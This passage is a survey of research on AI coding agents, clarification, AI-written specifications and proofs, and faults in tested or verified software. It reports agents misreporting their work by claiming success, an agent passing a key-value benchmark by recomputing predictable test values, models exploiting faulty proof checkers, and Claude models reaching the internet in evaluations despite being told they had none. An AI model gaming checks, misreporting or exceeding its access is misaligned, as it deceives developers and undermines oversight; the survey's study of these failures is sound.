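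Larger projects give a model more to infer from. In the Hidden setting of Ambig-SWE, Claude Sonnet 4 compensated for missing details by exploring the code at length and trying several solutions, while Qwen 3 Coder relied on prior knowledge. One summary concerned how a program reads two-digit years. Qwen drew on the relevant internet standards, identified the program's fixed cutoff as the problem, and wrote a correct fix. Vijayvargiya and colleagues raise the possibility that the real fix was also in Qwen's training data, since SWE-bench is public.

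Records of real use also support the objection. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. A language model rated how far each session had met the user's requests, and 87.5% scored at least 50 out of 100. Human raters gave similar scores on a sample. Agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification, so most of the success came without it.

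The objection is right about requirements that follow from convention, the surrounding code or examples. It doesn't cover cases where two sensible users type the same words into the same project but want different things. No agent, however capable, has grounds for treating them differently unless it knows something else about them, such as their earlier requests, which is also information about what they want. A stronger model can infer more from the code and examples and so needs to ask less often, but the code and examples also record what somebody wanted.

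### Simulated users and real ones

Nearly all the "users" in these experiments were language models or reference solutions with access to the answer. This makes the experiments cheap and repeatable, but it also assumes that a complete, fixed intent exists before the work begins. Where a real client had changed a requirement, Li and colleagues used the final confirmed version in SWE-Clar, so the tasks don't include changes of mind. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) replays recorded sessions with new agents, and its simulated user asks only for what the real user asked for, even if the new agent's work might have prompted other requests. Such a user can't discover a requirement by seeing the software in use, like the manager who discovers a rule about refunds when the first large one goes out.

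Simulated users can be convincing and still know too much. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators saw pairs of sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and mistook the simulated one for the real one 46% of the time, close to chance. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a session in which the real user complained that the colours on the screen weren't updating, while the simulated user named the faulty line and dictated the fix. That simulator put code in its messages about three and a half times as often as real users did. An agent that does well with such a simulator may do worse with a person who can only describe what they see.

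In SWE-chat, real users objected to the agent's work or interrupted it in about half of all turns. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and keeps correcting the details. Users changed their goal midway in only 5% to 8% of sessions, so a fixed goal is a fair assumption for most sessions. But even users with a fixed goal mention many details only after seeing them done wrong.

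In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what such corrections are about. They used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions, some from SWE-chat, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. An episode could have more than one label.

| What went wrong | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent broke a rule that the developer had stated | 38% |
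| The agent misread what the developer wanted | 27% |
| The agent misreported its own work, for example by claiming success | 23% |
| The code was faulty | 18% |

In 44% of the misreadings, the developer had left a gap in the request. One developer asked for pagination, meaning numbered pages, and got a page that keeps loading as the reader scrolls. These cases, about 12% of all episodes, are the ones a well-chosen question would most plausibly have prevented. Much more often, the developer had already said what they wanted and the agent hadn't done it. A checker could in principle catch those failures if somebody turned the developer's rule into a check.

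In practice the developer did the checking. Most logs don't show whether anybody fixed the problem. In 91% of the cases where they do, the agent made the correction after the developer objected, and in 3% it noticed the mistake by itself. Tang and colleagues could count only the problems that a developer complained about in the conversation, so their figures leave out misreadings that the developer fixed silently or never noticed.

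## Experiments with specifications and proofs written by AI

AI models can now do much of the work of turning a developer's stated rules into checks that a machine can run. The next problem is how to tell whether those checks match the rules.

Lahiri uses the term "intent formalization" for automatically turning an informal request into formal statements that a machine can check. The statements can cover a little of the request or all of it.

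| Kind of statement | Example | How a machine uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | [1,2,3,2,4] should give [1,3,4] | Runs the program on that input |
| Code contract | A Python assertion that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input | Evaluates the assertion each time the program runs |
| Logical contract | The same condition in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier | Tries to prove the condition for every input before the program runs |
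| Domain-specific language | The layout of a network message, in a notation made for message formats | Generates the program from the description |

A system called 3DGen used AI agents to translate the written standards for 20 network formats into descriptions in a specialised notation. A compiler then generated code for reading the messages that provably matches those descriptions. The descriptions themselves could still differ from the standards, because the proof doesn't cover the agents' translation.

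Lahiri considers validating specifications the main bottleneck, since only the user can say whether a specification is right. In experiments, researchers avoid this problem by replacing the user's judgment with something else, usually a set of answers that somebody has already approved.

### Testing a specification

Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, turned soundness and completeness into measurements that need only a set of inputs with their right outputs. A specification is sound on those tests if it accepts every right output. To measure completeness, a tool alters each output in up to five ways and counts how many of the altered outputs the specification rejects:

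completeness = altered outputs rejected / all altered outputs

Both measures are necessary. A specification consisting only of the word "true" accepts every right output, but it also accepts every wrong one, so it scores 0 for completeness.

Neither measure requires a finished program. The tool replaces the function's body with a line that returns the output being checked, then runs Dafny's verifier to see whether the postcondition holds.

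One of the specifications came from GPT-4, which had to write a Dafny function that finds the elements two arrays have in common. In plainer notation, its postcondition was:

```
for every x:    if x is in the result, x is in both arrays
for all i < j:  result[i] differs from result[j]
```

Expert reviewers had rated this specification as strong. For the arrays [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], it accepts the right answer, [4,5], and rejects [6], because 6 is not in the second array. But it also accepts [4] and [5], and its completeness score is 0.6. It accepts the empty list too, since an empty list contains nothing that could break either rule, so a program that always returned one could have a valid proof. Changing "if" to "if and only if" in the first line fixes this by requiring every shared number to appear in the result.

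The tool could handle 64 of the 153 specifications in the dataset, and its scores mostly agreed with the experts' ratings. It found at least two more specifications rated "strong" that were too weak. One was for a function that should return the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. The specification required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so for [1,5] it would accept 1,000 as well as the correct answer, 4.

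Three other specifications rated "strong" failed the soundness test, but in those cases the expected outputs were wrong. Somebody had written 25 as the cube of 5 while copying the tests from Python.

The dataset also contains the "remove duplicates" problem. GPT-4 wrote a specification that keeps one copy of each repeated value, and the tool marked it as wrong only because the tests required removing every copy.

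The choice of altered outputs matters too. For lists, the tool drops a number or inserts a random one. Lahiri's own pair of postconditions for drop-all wrongly allows [1,1,3,4] when the right answer is [1,3,4]. Dropping a number from [1,3,4] always violates the pair, and so does inserting a number, unless that number is 1, 3 or 4. Five random changes could easily include no such insertion, so the pair could get a perfect score. Lahiri accepts that the alterations should resemble mistakes that people and AI models make.

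### Postconditions that catch real bugs

Endres and colleagues got more realistic mistakes by having GPT-3.5 write hundreds of solutions to each HumanEval problem and keeping the wrong ones. They then asked GPT-4 for postconditions and measured how many of the wrong programs each postcondition rejected.

GPT-4's simpler postconditions were right more often but caught fewer wrong programs. When the prompt asked for a postcondition that covered the whole task, 63% of GPT-4's answers were right, and the right ones rejected 85% of the wrong programs on average. When the prompt asked for a simple postcondition about one aspect of the task, 77% were right, but the right ones rejected only 52%.

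In a sample of the simple postconditions, almost half included a type check, such as "the result is an integer". Type checks were the weakest kind and rejected 27% of the wrong programs, while equations relating the result to the input rejected 89%.

The more practical experiment used Defects4J, a collection of bugs that developers had found and fixed in large Java projects. For 525 of these bugs, GPT-4 and the open model StarChat wrote ten postconditions for each function that the fix changed. They worked from the comments in the source file, with or without the faulty code. A postcondition counted as catching a bug if the faulty version violated it and the fixed version passed every test with it in place.

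Together the two models caught 64 bugs, or about one in eight. The best single combination of model and prompt caught 47, or 9%.

In one of them, a function wraps text to fit on the screen. Its comment describes the width as the number of characters to display per line, but the function made every line after the first too long. Given the comment but not the code, GPT-4 wrote a postcondition that no line may be longer than the width. The developers had stated what they wanted in the comment, but nothing had checked the code against it.

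Daikon, which infers conditions from a program's runs, did much worse. It produced a condition that distinguished the faulty version from the fixed one for only three of the 101 bugs that the models or a test-generating tool had caught, and two of those conditions were wrong in general. Daikon learned from runs of the faulty program, which don't show what the developers wanted.

The one-in-eight figure depends on having the fixed program to check which postconditions are right. In the best setting, only 39% of GPT-4's postconditions compiled and held for the fixed version. A developer who has only the faulty program would also see alarms from wrong postconditions, and would have to decide for each alarm whether to change the program or the postcondition.

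### Benchmarks for specifications and proofs

*VERINA*, *CLEVER* and *VeriContest* test whether a model can write a program, a formal specification and a proof that the program meets the specification. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) contains 189 tasks in the proof language Lean, and *CLEVER* contains 161 in the same language. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,006 programming-contest problems in Rust and a verifier called Verus.

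| Task, with one attempt | OpenAI's o3 on Verina | GPT-5.5 on VeriContest |
|---|---|---|
| Write the program | 72.6% | 97.5% |
| Write the specification | 52.3% | 57.2% |
| Write the proof | 4.9% | 13.8% |
| Write all three from the description | Not listed | 6.8% |

These were the best results among the general-purpose models in each study. The problems and languages differ between studies, so the columns don't measure progress from one year to the next.

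The figures for proofs are already out of date. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (October 2026) restated VeriContest's specifications as 1,325 Lean theorems in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 each. A second run tried the cheaper GPT-6 Luna first and used Opus only where Luna failed. It also proved every theorem, for about a third of the cost.

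The model could submit each proof up to 40 times and read the errors, so the results aren't comparable with single-attempt scores. But Serbanuta and colleagues also tried the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, allowing ten attempts, and Opus solved 49. Proofs are no longer hard to get for small programs of this kind when somebody supplies the specification.

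The step before that, getting the specification, is less settled. Serbanuta and colleagues started from specifications that experts had reviewed, and even restating them in a new notation took some checking. The benchmark's tests could check 658 of the 1,007 restated specifications. They had 171 of the other 349 checked individually and a sample of 40 from the rest reviewed, and found none that were wrong or weaker than the original. They don't yet know how well the method will work on customers' programs, where somebody has to write the specification from scratch.

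GPT-5.5 scored 57% on specifications, but 72% of its failures were syntax errors in Verus's unfamiliar notation rather than misunderstandings of the request. About 12% of all its specifications were well formed but wrong, and most of those were wrong only about which inputs the program has to accept. Better models will probably make far fewer syntax errors.

However, the benchmarks make requests easier to understand than real ones usually are. VeriContest's descriptions have a median length of 206 words. Some of the descriptions that Ye and colleagues started from were too short and ambiguous to write a specification from, so they rewrote them by hand. A person had therefore decided what phrases like "remove duplicates" should mean before a model saw those tasks.

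### Mistakes in expert-approved specifications

VeriContest also provides evidence that specifications are hard for people to judge. AI agents drafted most of the reference specifications, and at least two experts reviewed each problem. The whole process turned up 132 specifications (13%) that needed correcting.

Human reviewers found 45 of these in the finished problems. Another 60 were found only when a tool called Post2Exe turned postconditions into programs and ran them on thousands of wrong answers. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number isn't there. Its original specification accepted the wrong answer [−9,−8].

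In another case, the problem was to use up given numbers of tomato and cheese slices. The specification allowed a two-number answer only when a solution existed, but didn't require one whenever there was one, so a program that always returned an empty answer would satisfy it. The two reviewers disagreed about whether this was a fault. As in the shared-elements example, the condition works in one direction but should work in both. This mistake seems easy to overlook because everything in the specification is true.

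Two reviewers judged the postconditions that Post2Exe couldn't handle, and their initial verdicts agreed 86% of the time. They were judging against a written contest problem, so they didn't have to guess what a client wanted.

Models can write much weaker specifications than these. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a correct program for the sorted-list problem and proved that it met its postcondition, which required only that the result have two elements. The program passed every test and the verifier accepted it, but a program that always returned [0,0] would also satisfy that postcondition.

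### "Verified but Vacuous"

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how much the proofs in such systems establish. They argue that a single figure for "verified" programs mixes up three questions: whether the verifier accepts the proof, whether the proved statement refers to the specification, and whether the specification captures the request.

Vempaty and colleagues first reran a 2025 system by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula with Claude Opus 4.7 as the model. The model writes each program in Dafny, and once the verifier accepts it, a compiler translates it into Python. Vempaty's group then searched the accepted programs for postconditions and for references to the specification's predicates, the named conditions that define a correct result.

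| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that the verifier accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs whose postcondition refers to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. The verifier proved some things about these programs, for instance that they finish, but not that they do the task.

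The model was following its instructions, since the example in its prompt, which Vempaty and colleagues copied from the original paper, also has no postcondition. The example lists expected results in a form that Dafny assumes to be true during the proof and checks only when the program runs. Most of the programs were also reasonable, with 92.6% of the HumanEval attempts passing the basic tests and 77.4% passing the extended ones. But the label "99.1% verified" is misleading, because a reader would naturally take it to mean that the programs are correct.

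Vempaty and colleagues warn that a proof isn't necessarily empty just because it doesn't refer to the specification. A programmer can write "the result equals twice the input" directly in the postcondition, and the researchers' check would reject it for not using a named predicate. Conversely, a predicate called MaxCorrect might require only that the result is not negative. A program that returns 0 as the largest number in [5,3,7] would then pass both the verifier and the check.

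This caveat applies to the 3.4% of accepted HumanEval programs that had a postcondition without a reference. It doesn't apply to the 94.7% that had no postcondition, because the verifier had nothing to prove about their results.

In all three benchmarks, programs with a postcondition passed their tests less often than programs without one, by 6.5 to 14 percentage points. The model may have written more postconditions for harder problems, so this gap isn't evidence that writing them makes programs worse.

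Tools can detect some of these empty specifications without asking anyone. A specification that doesn't constrain the code is bad whatever the user wants, just as a crash is usually bad whatever the program is for. Vempaty and colleagues' check takes less than a hundredth of a second per component. AxDafny, another 2026 system, rejects missing and trivially true postconditions, as well as tricks that switch off the verifier.

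### Proofs that refer to the specification and still fail

Vempaty and colleagues built a stricter system, VCG, that enforces their check. Separate AI agents split a problem into components, write a specification for each, write the code and construct the proofs. VCG counts a component as verified only if it has a postcondition that refers to the specification. The researchers ran VCG on two sets of Rust problems, then ran hidden tests on the programs whose components were all verified.

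| | MBPP-Rust | LeetCode problems from VeriContest |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Fully verified programs | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Fully verified programs that failed hidden tests | 124 (11.5%) | 229 (14.8%) |

An incomplete or mistaken specification is one likely cause of these failures. It's also possible that the components are each correct but fail when combined, that the translation from Dafny to Rust changed the program's behavior, or that the hidden test is wrong. Vempaty and colleagues didn't sort the failures by cause.

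Of the 1,316 fully verified LeetCode programs that passed their tests, only 535 (41%) had specifications that matched VeriContest's references. The other 59% were apparently correct and had valid proofs, but the proofs were for specifications that didn't match the ones experts had approved.

Some of those mismatches may be harmless. The comparison requires the model's specification to allow exactly the same inputs as the reference, and a user might not care whether a function also accepts a list longer than the contest permits. But a user who relied on the proof instead of the tests could not tell the harmless mismatches from the rest.

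### Asking the user to confirm a specification

Users could check the specification before anything is proved, but in VeriContest that would be hardly less work than reading the program, since the median reference specification has 26 lines and the median program 33. Few users know the notation, and the expert reviews show that knowing it isn't enough. Several tools are therefore designed to reduce or simplify what the user has to judge. TiCoder does this with single examples, while others work with whole specifications.

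Clover, from 2024, checks a function's code, comment and formal specification against each other. Lahiri counts this kind of comparison among the signals that could help validate a specification. A tool can find a disagreement without the user, and the disagreement shows that at least one of the three is wrong. In the Java text-wrapping function, for example, the comment and the code disagreed.

Agreement between the code, specification and comment is weaker evidence, particularly if one model wrote all three. Suppose a user asks for a function that removes duplicates, meaning that it should drop every number that appears more than once. If the model writes code that keeps one copy of each number, and a specification and comment that describe the same behavior, the three agree and the check passes, even though the code doesn't do what the user wanted. The comparison reflects the user's intent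 only if the user wrote the specification or comment, or read one of them carefully.

claimcheck, a tool from 2026, translates in the opposite direction, from the formal proof back into plain language, so that somebody can compare the result with the original request. This would expose the postcondition about the length of a list immediately. "The program returns two numbers" is plainly not what anyone meant by finding the first and last positions of a number.

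The fault in the shared-elements specification would be harder to catch this way. A faithful translation is "everything in the result is in both arrays, and nothing appears twice", and a reader has to notice that this doesn't require the result to include every shared element. A looser translation, such as "returns the elements that both arrays share", would hide the fault. A translation that said only that the function "removes duplicates from the list" would match the request word for word on either reading.

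The third approach is to write the specification in a language that the user can read. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes Astrogator, a system for Ansible, which is a language for setting up and managing servers. Astrogator expresses the user's request as a formal query that looks like simple English, and the user confirms that the query matches what they meant. A verifier then checks AI-written programs against the query.

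Councilman and colleagues define the user's intent as the set of all programs the user would accept. No tool can test whether a program belongs to that set, because only the user knows what it contains. They therefore regard the user's confirmation as unavoidable rather than a design choice.

The query also leaves some details open, so it allows more than the user would accept. Astrogator therefore lists the things a program assumes or does beyond the query, such as relying on a user account that may not exist. The user then has to say whether to accept them.

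One of their examples is a request to copy a file from one path to another. In Ansible, this could mean copying within the remote server, from the administrator's machine to the server, or from the server to the administrator's machine. Councilman and colleagues meant the first, but all six AI models they tried wrote programs for the second. TiCoder looks for points on which candidate programs disagree, so it might never reveal this ambiguity. A query has to specify "remote" or "controller" for each path, so the user sees the choice.

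The query language also lets users omit details they can't be expected to know. A user can confirm "install numpy" without knowing that the package for this Python library is called python3-numpy on Debian, a version of Linux. Astrogator looks up the name in a list that its developers compiled by hand.

To evaluate the verifier, Councilman and colleagues collected 1,260 AI-written programs for 21 tasks and tested them on virtual machines.

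| | Accepted by Astrogator | Rejected by Astrogator |
|---|---|---|
| 334 programs that were right | 277 (83%) | 57 (17%) |
| 926 programs that were wrong | 70 (8%) | 856 (92%) |

Of the programs that Astrogator accepted, 80% were correct, compared with 27% of all the programs. The models were weak by current standards, so the 27% figure would be higher today.

Of the 70 wrong programs that Astrogator accepted, 49 came from a single task, copying a file within the server. These 49 programs copied the file from the administrator's machine instead. Astrogator accepted them because the result would be right if the file on that machine had the same contents as the one on the server. It lists this assumption in its output, and a user who read the list would probably object. But nobody was asked to review the assumptions in the evaluation, and every program that satisfied the query counted as accepted.

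Councilman and colleagues also wrote the formal queries themselves. The experiment therefore measures how well the verifier works when the query is right, not how often an AI model would write the right query or how often a user without programming experience would approve a wrong one. They designed the query language to reduce the risk of wrong approvals, but they didn't test it on users.

The method also depends on Ansible's narrow purpose. Its programs mostly install software, change files and manage accounts, so a short list of verbs covers most of what people ask for. Councilman and colleagues expect the approach to suit other specialised languages better than general-purpose ones, which have no such list.

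## Faults reported in tested and proved software in use

Experiments measure how well checks work on tasks that researchers have prepared. Other evidence comes from software that developers tested or proved before release. Two groups of researchers have systematically searched such software for faults.

### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several servers that keep copies of the same data, so it can carry on when one of them fails. The servers follow a protocol, a set of rules for agreeing on changes, and programmers often make mistakes when implementing one. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs by reading the code and specifications, and by running the systems while duplicating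 network messages and making disk operations fail.

| Where the bug lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding code and libraries that the proofs took on trust | 11 | Verdi erased its old snapshot of the data before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success when the prover had crashed |
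| The proved protocols | 0 | None |

Most of the 11 bugs in the first row came from wrong assumptions about the network, the disk or memory. Chapar's algorithm, for instance, assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated message could overwrite a new value with an old one. This is a model gap, a difference between the conditions assumed in checking and those met in use. The proof for Verdi didn't cover memory use, and a function generated from the proved code ran out of memory when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

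The released IronFleet program filtered out repeated requests, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers agreed that the specification omitted this requirement but didn't consider it a bug, because they understood the promised property differently. They added a comment to the code to make the limit clear.

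The build tool illustrates an evaluation gap. It stopped reading the verifier's output after the first message, so it missed a second message reporting that the prover had crashed. After such a crash, the tool would have accepted any program.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for mistakes in the protocols, but found none. In a sample of 555 bugs reported over one year in four unverified systems, 12 were protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. The researchers' explanation is that a proved component can violate its proved properties only if developers make matching mistakes in the code and in the specification or the verifier.

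They warn against comparing the totals, because the verified systems were research prototypes, while the unverified ones had far more features and users. Jones (2017) objected in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a system safety mailing list, that the useful comparison is with systems checked by other techniques. Developers need to know which technique gives the most reliable software for the same resources, and the study doesn't show that.

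### C compilers tested at random

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers against the C language standard instead of a user's wishes. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that have only one meaning under the standard. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to more than 325 bug reports to the teams behind 11 compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and translated others incorrectly without warning. One version of GCC, a widely used compiler, translated a comparison so that 1 counted as greater than 255. The compilers' own test suites had missed these bugs.

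One of the 11 was CompCert, a compiler with a proof that covers most of its work but not all. Csmith exposed three kinds of fault in it:

- Six errors in the front end, the part that reads the source code, which the proof didn't cover at that time. They made CompCert produce wrong programs without warning.
- Two errors from an incomplete description of the PowerPC processor, which didn't state that a certain number had to fit into 16 bits. Another tool caught the oversized numbers before they could do harm.
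- A handful of crashes.

The other compilers also had many bugs in the middle stage, which rewrites a program to make it faster. CompCert's proof covers that stage, and Csmith found no errors there in about six years of processor time. Partly in response to the bug reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, the development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong translations.

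Whether a fault in unproved code is a model gap or an evaluation gap depends on where the program ends. A fault in CompCert's front end is a model gap if the program is only the proved core, since the front end is then part of the assumed surroundings, but it is an evaluation gap if the program is the whole compiler, since nobody had checked that part thoroughly enough.

### A proof about integers of unlimited size

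Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that can't contain the target, and repeating. In his textbook *Programming Pearls*, Jon Bentley presents a version that he proved correct and then tested. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) reported that this version contains a bug that had gone unnoticed for about two decades. Bloch's own version, in Java's standard library, had the same bug.

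The program finds the middle by adding the lowest and highest positions and dividing by 2. In Java, an ordinary integer can't exceed 2,147,483,647, and larger sums wrap round to negative numbers. If the search has narrowed to positions 1,200,000,000 to 1,400,000,000, the sum should be 2,600,000,000 but becomes −1,694,967,296, and half of that is −847,483,648. No list has a negative position, so the Java program stops with an error. A C program may read unrelated memory instead.

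This is a model gap. Everybody wants the search to find the entry, and the proof is valid for integers of unlimited size. The same calculation is correct in Python because its integers have no upper limit. Academia Sinica's *a survey of binary search* notes that people have argued ever since over whether the fault lies in the algorithm or in the integer type. Either way, it is easily repaired by adding half the distance between the two positions to the lower one, which gives 1,300,000,000 here.

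A programmer could recognise this fault without consulting a user, but it occurred only on lists with more than a billion entries. Few machines could hold such a list when Bentley wrote the proof.

### The store that didn't keep its data

A key-value store is a simple database that saves a value under a key and returns it on request. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes Jitskit, a system in which AI agents write a whole store from a specification and then revise it for speed. After about 12 rounds without progress, Jitskit reported that one store had become six times faster. A reviewer, surprised by the gain, read the code and found that the function that reads values contained a random-number generator, which the store used to recreate its test data.

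The benchmark computed each test value from the key and a small seed, so the agent's store kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value whenever a test read it. The tests passed because the recomputed values were correct.

Krentsel and colleagues assign this case to both outer gaps, because no requirement obliged the store to keep whatever values its clients supply, and the benchmark's values were predictable in a way that real data isn't. The first reason is debatable. The example specification that Liu and colleagues print already requires a read to return the last value written, and the shortcut breaks that rule as soon as a client saves an arbitrary value. If the agent was working from a similar specification, the written requirement was adequate, and the fault lay in testing the program only with values it could compute itself.

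Whether another of Jitskit's shortcuts is acceptable depends much more on the user. In one set of recorded requests, the keys were whole numbers with almost no gaps, so the agent used each key directly as a position in memory. This is fast, but a store built this way would silently return wrong results for keys that are text or widely scattered numbers. Liu and colleagues treat the shortcut as a cheat unless the user will have only closely spaced numbers as keys. In that case it is a sensible optimisation, and the user should write the assumption into the specification.

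In a third case, an implicit oracle exposed a missing requirement. The specification for one store allowed 8 GB of memory. The agent's store used all 8 GB while idle and ran out within 30 seconds of testing. The person who wrote the specification had assumed that any reasonable design would leave some memory free. Once the researchers added a field for free memory, the agent left about 15% free.

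None of these stores reached real users, so they are evidence about what tests accept and not about failures in use.

### Requirements and surroundings that change

A program can also be right when it passes its checks and become wrong later without anyone changing it. Krentsel and colleagues list change as one of four sources of a requirement gap, along with omission, ambiguity and conflict. Suppose a payroll program and its tests both contain the current tax rate. When the rate changes, every test still passes, because the tests check the old requirement.

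The model can go out of date in the same way. In one example, a program that ran correctly on a graphics processor fails after a driver update reduces the memory available to it, even though nobody's wishes have changed. Unlike the payroll fault, this failure might show up if the old tests were run again on the updated machine.

### Bugs around and inside Lean

Several reports from 2026 concern software proved with Lean. One covers lean-zip, a library that compresses and decompresses data. Its developers proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, for any file smaller than a gigabyte. *who watches the watchers*, on kirancodes.me, describes an experiment in which a Claude agent attacked the library over a weekend with a fuzzer and memory-error detectors. In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the proved code.

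It did find two other bugs. One allowed a denial of service, in which an attacker stops a program from serving its users. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs need. jmason.ie (2026) quotes the author's conclusion that the first came from a missing specification and the second from code that the proof assumes is correct. The first is therefore a requirement gap and the second a model gap. The theorem about compression covers only files that the library itself has compressed, not files made by an attacker. A release note from Lean (2026) records an April fix for a memory error that, like Bloch's bug, began with an integer growing too large.

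Singh (2026), in *Breaking LeanMultisig zkVM Shamir (Part 1)*, reported three bugs in cryptographic code that supplies random numbers to formally verified components. One let someone reuse an old cryptographic proof with a different input.

Lean's proof checker has also had faults, which are evaluation gaps. In July, a release note from Lean (2026) announced a fix for a bug that let a malicious program make the checker accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. Days earlier, according to Openwall (2026), somebody had published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers, and both Lean's checker and an independent one had accepted it. The independent checker had a different bug, and a single proof could exploit both. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another bug, which affected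 every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

Someone has to exploit the July bug deliberately, so it probably doesn't affect proofs written in good faith. It matters more when a model is rewarded for getting proofs accepted, because models have learned to exploit reliable faults in other checkers. All of these bugs have fixes, and none of the fixes required anyone to decide what a user wanted.

### Sixteen fixes to Anthropic's agent toolkit

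In September 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, posted the results of an experiment with the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents. Cherny had asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize the toolkit's code in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a notation for describing how systems behave over time. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs, including race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two tasks finishes first.

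Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, accept that the bugs were real and call the method an excellent way to find more. But they deny that the method shows whether the code is correct. When an AI model writes the formal description of a program, the specification and the proof, Lean checks only that the proof follows from the description and the specification. Somebody still has to establish that the description matches the program and that the specification matches what people want.

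Descriptions of programs often don't match the code. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark that asked Claude to describe how the program Etcd implements Raft, a protocol for keeping servers in agreement. Claude returned essentially the description in the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Descriptions by leading models scored near 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real code.

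One example of a bad formal statement begins with a deliberate mistake, "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51". The right answer is 5 × 9 = 45. A model that translates mathematics into Lean added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

For the first problem, Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating programs into Lean with a tool that follows fixed rules, so that fixing a rule corrects every translation that used it. A check that takes less work is to run the formal description and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results.

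Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification, so they have an interest in saying that proofs still need experts. They also recommend translation tools of the kind the company uses in its own verification pipeline, which Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) describe in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*. Their argument still holds, because it follows from what a proof checker does, and Vempaty and colleagues found the same weakness in their experiments.

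The 16 fixes don't depend on the proofs, because a developer can confirm each bug in the real code. But nobody has reported how many bugs remain, or how many Claude would have found by reading the code alone.

### How often such faults occur

These reports can refute the claim that a program must be right if it passes its tests or has a proof, since one counterexample is enough, but they can't show how often such programs fail. The counts of 16 bugs in distributed systems and 325 in compilers depend on how long people looked as well as on the software. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many programs passed the same checks and worked.

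Publicity probably makes some faults look more common than they are, because a bug in a proved program attracts more attention than a proved program that works. Case reports may also understate requirement gaps. If a program does what its specification says but not what a user wanted, the user may ask for a new feature, work around the problem or give up instead of reporting a bug. Case reports are also a poor guide to the share of failures that each gap causes, because the faults researchers find depend on where they look. Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on source code and specifications, and say they may have missed bugs in other components that the proofs relied on.

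Few fault reports give a rate, but one about a test environment does. Krentsel and colleagues cite a review by Anthropic of 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations. In three of them, or about one in 47,000, Claude models reached the internet through a misconfigured environment and got into real organisations' systems, although they had been instructed that they had no internet access. Anthropic could calculate this rate because it also had records of the runs in which nothing went wrong. Developers rarely have such records for software in general.

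### Revising requirements from evidence in use

Since nobody can generally certify that the requirements and the model are complete, Krentsel and colleagues propose correcting them as evidence comes in. An agent's usual loop revises the program until it passes. They add an outer loop, the assurance-revision loop, which starts when a test, a monitor or a complaint casts doubt on a program:

1. Save the evidence needed to reproduce the behaviour.
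2. Decide whether the program, the requirements, the model, the evaluator or a safeguard has to change.
3. Make the change.
4. Run the agent's usual loop again.
5. Release the new version gradually, with limits on the harm it can do and a tested way to withdraw it.

Developers would require the key-value store to keep arbitrary values, change the benchmark to use unpredictable values, and perhaps add a monitor that compares what clients read with what they wrote. They would then release the store, starting with a small group of users. If they patched only the program, the next agent could find the same shortcut.

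People still decide what counts as acceptable, while agents can do much of the rest, such as reading logs and writing monitors. Krentsel and colleagues argue that extra AI reviewers can't replace those people if the reviewers work from the same incomplete requirements, because they may all miss the same omission.

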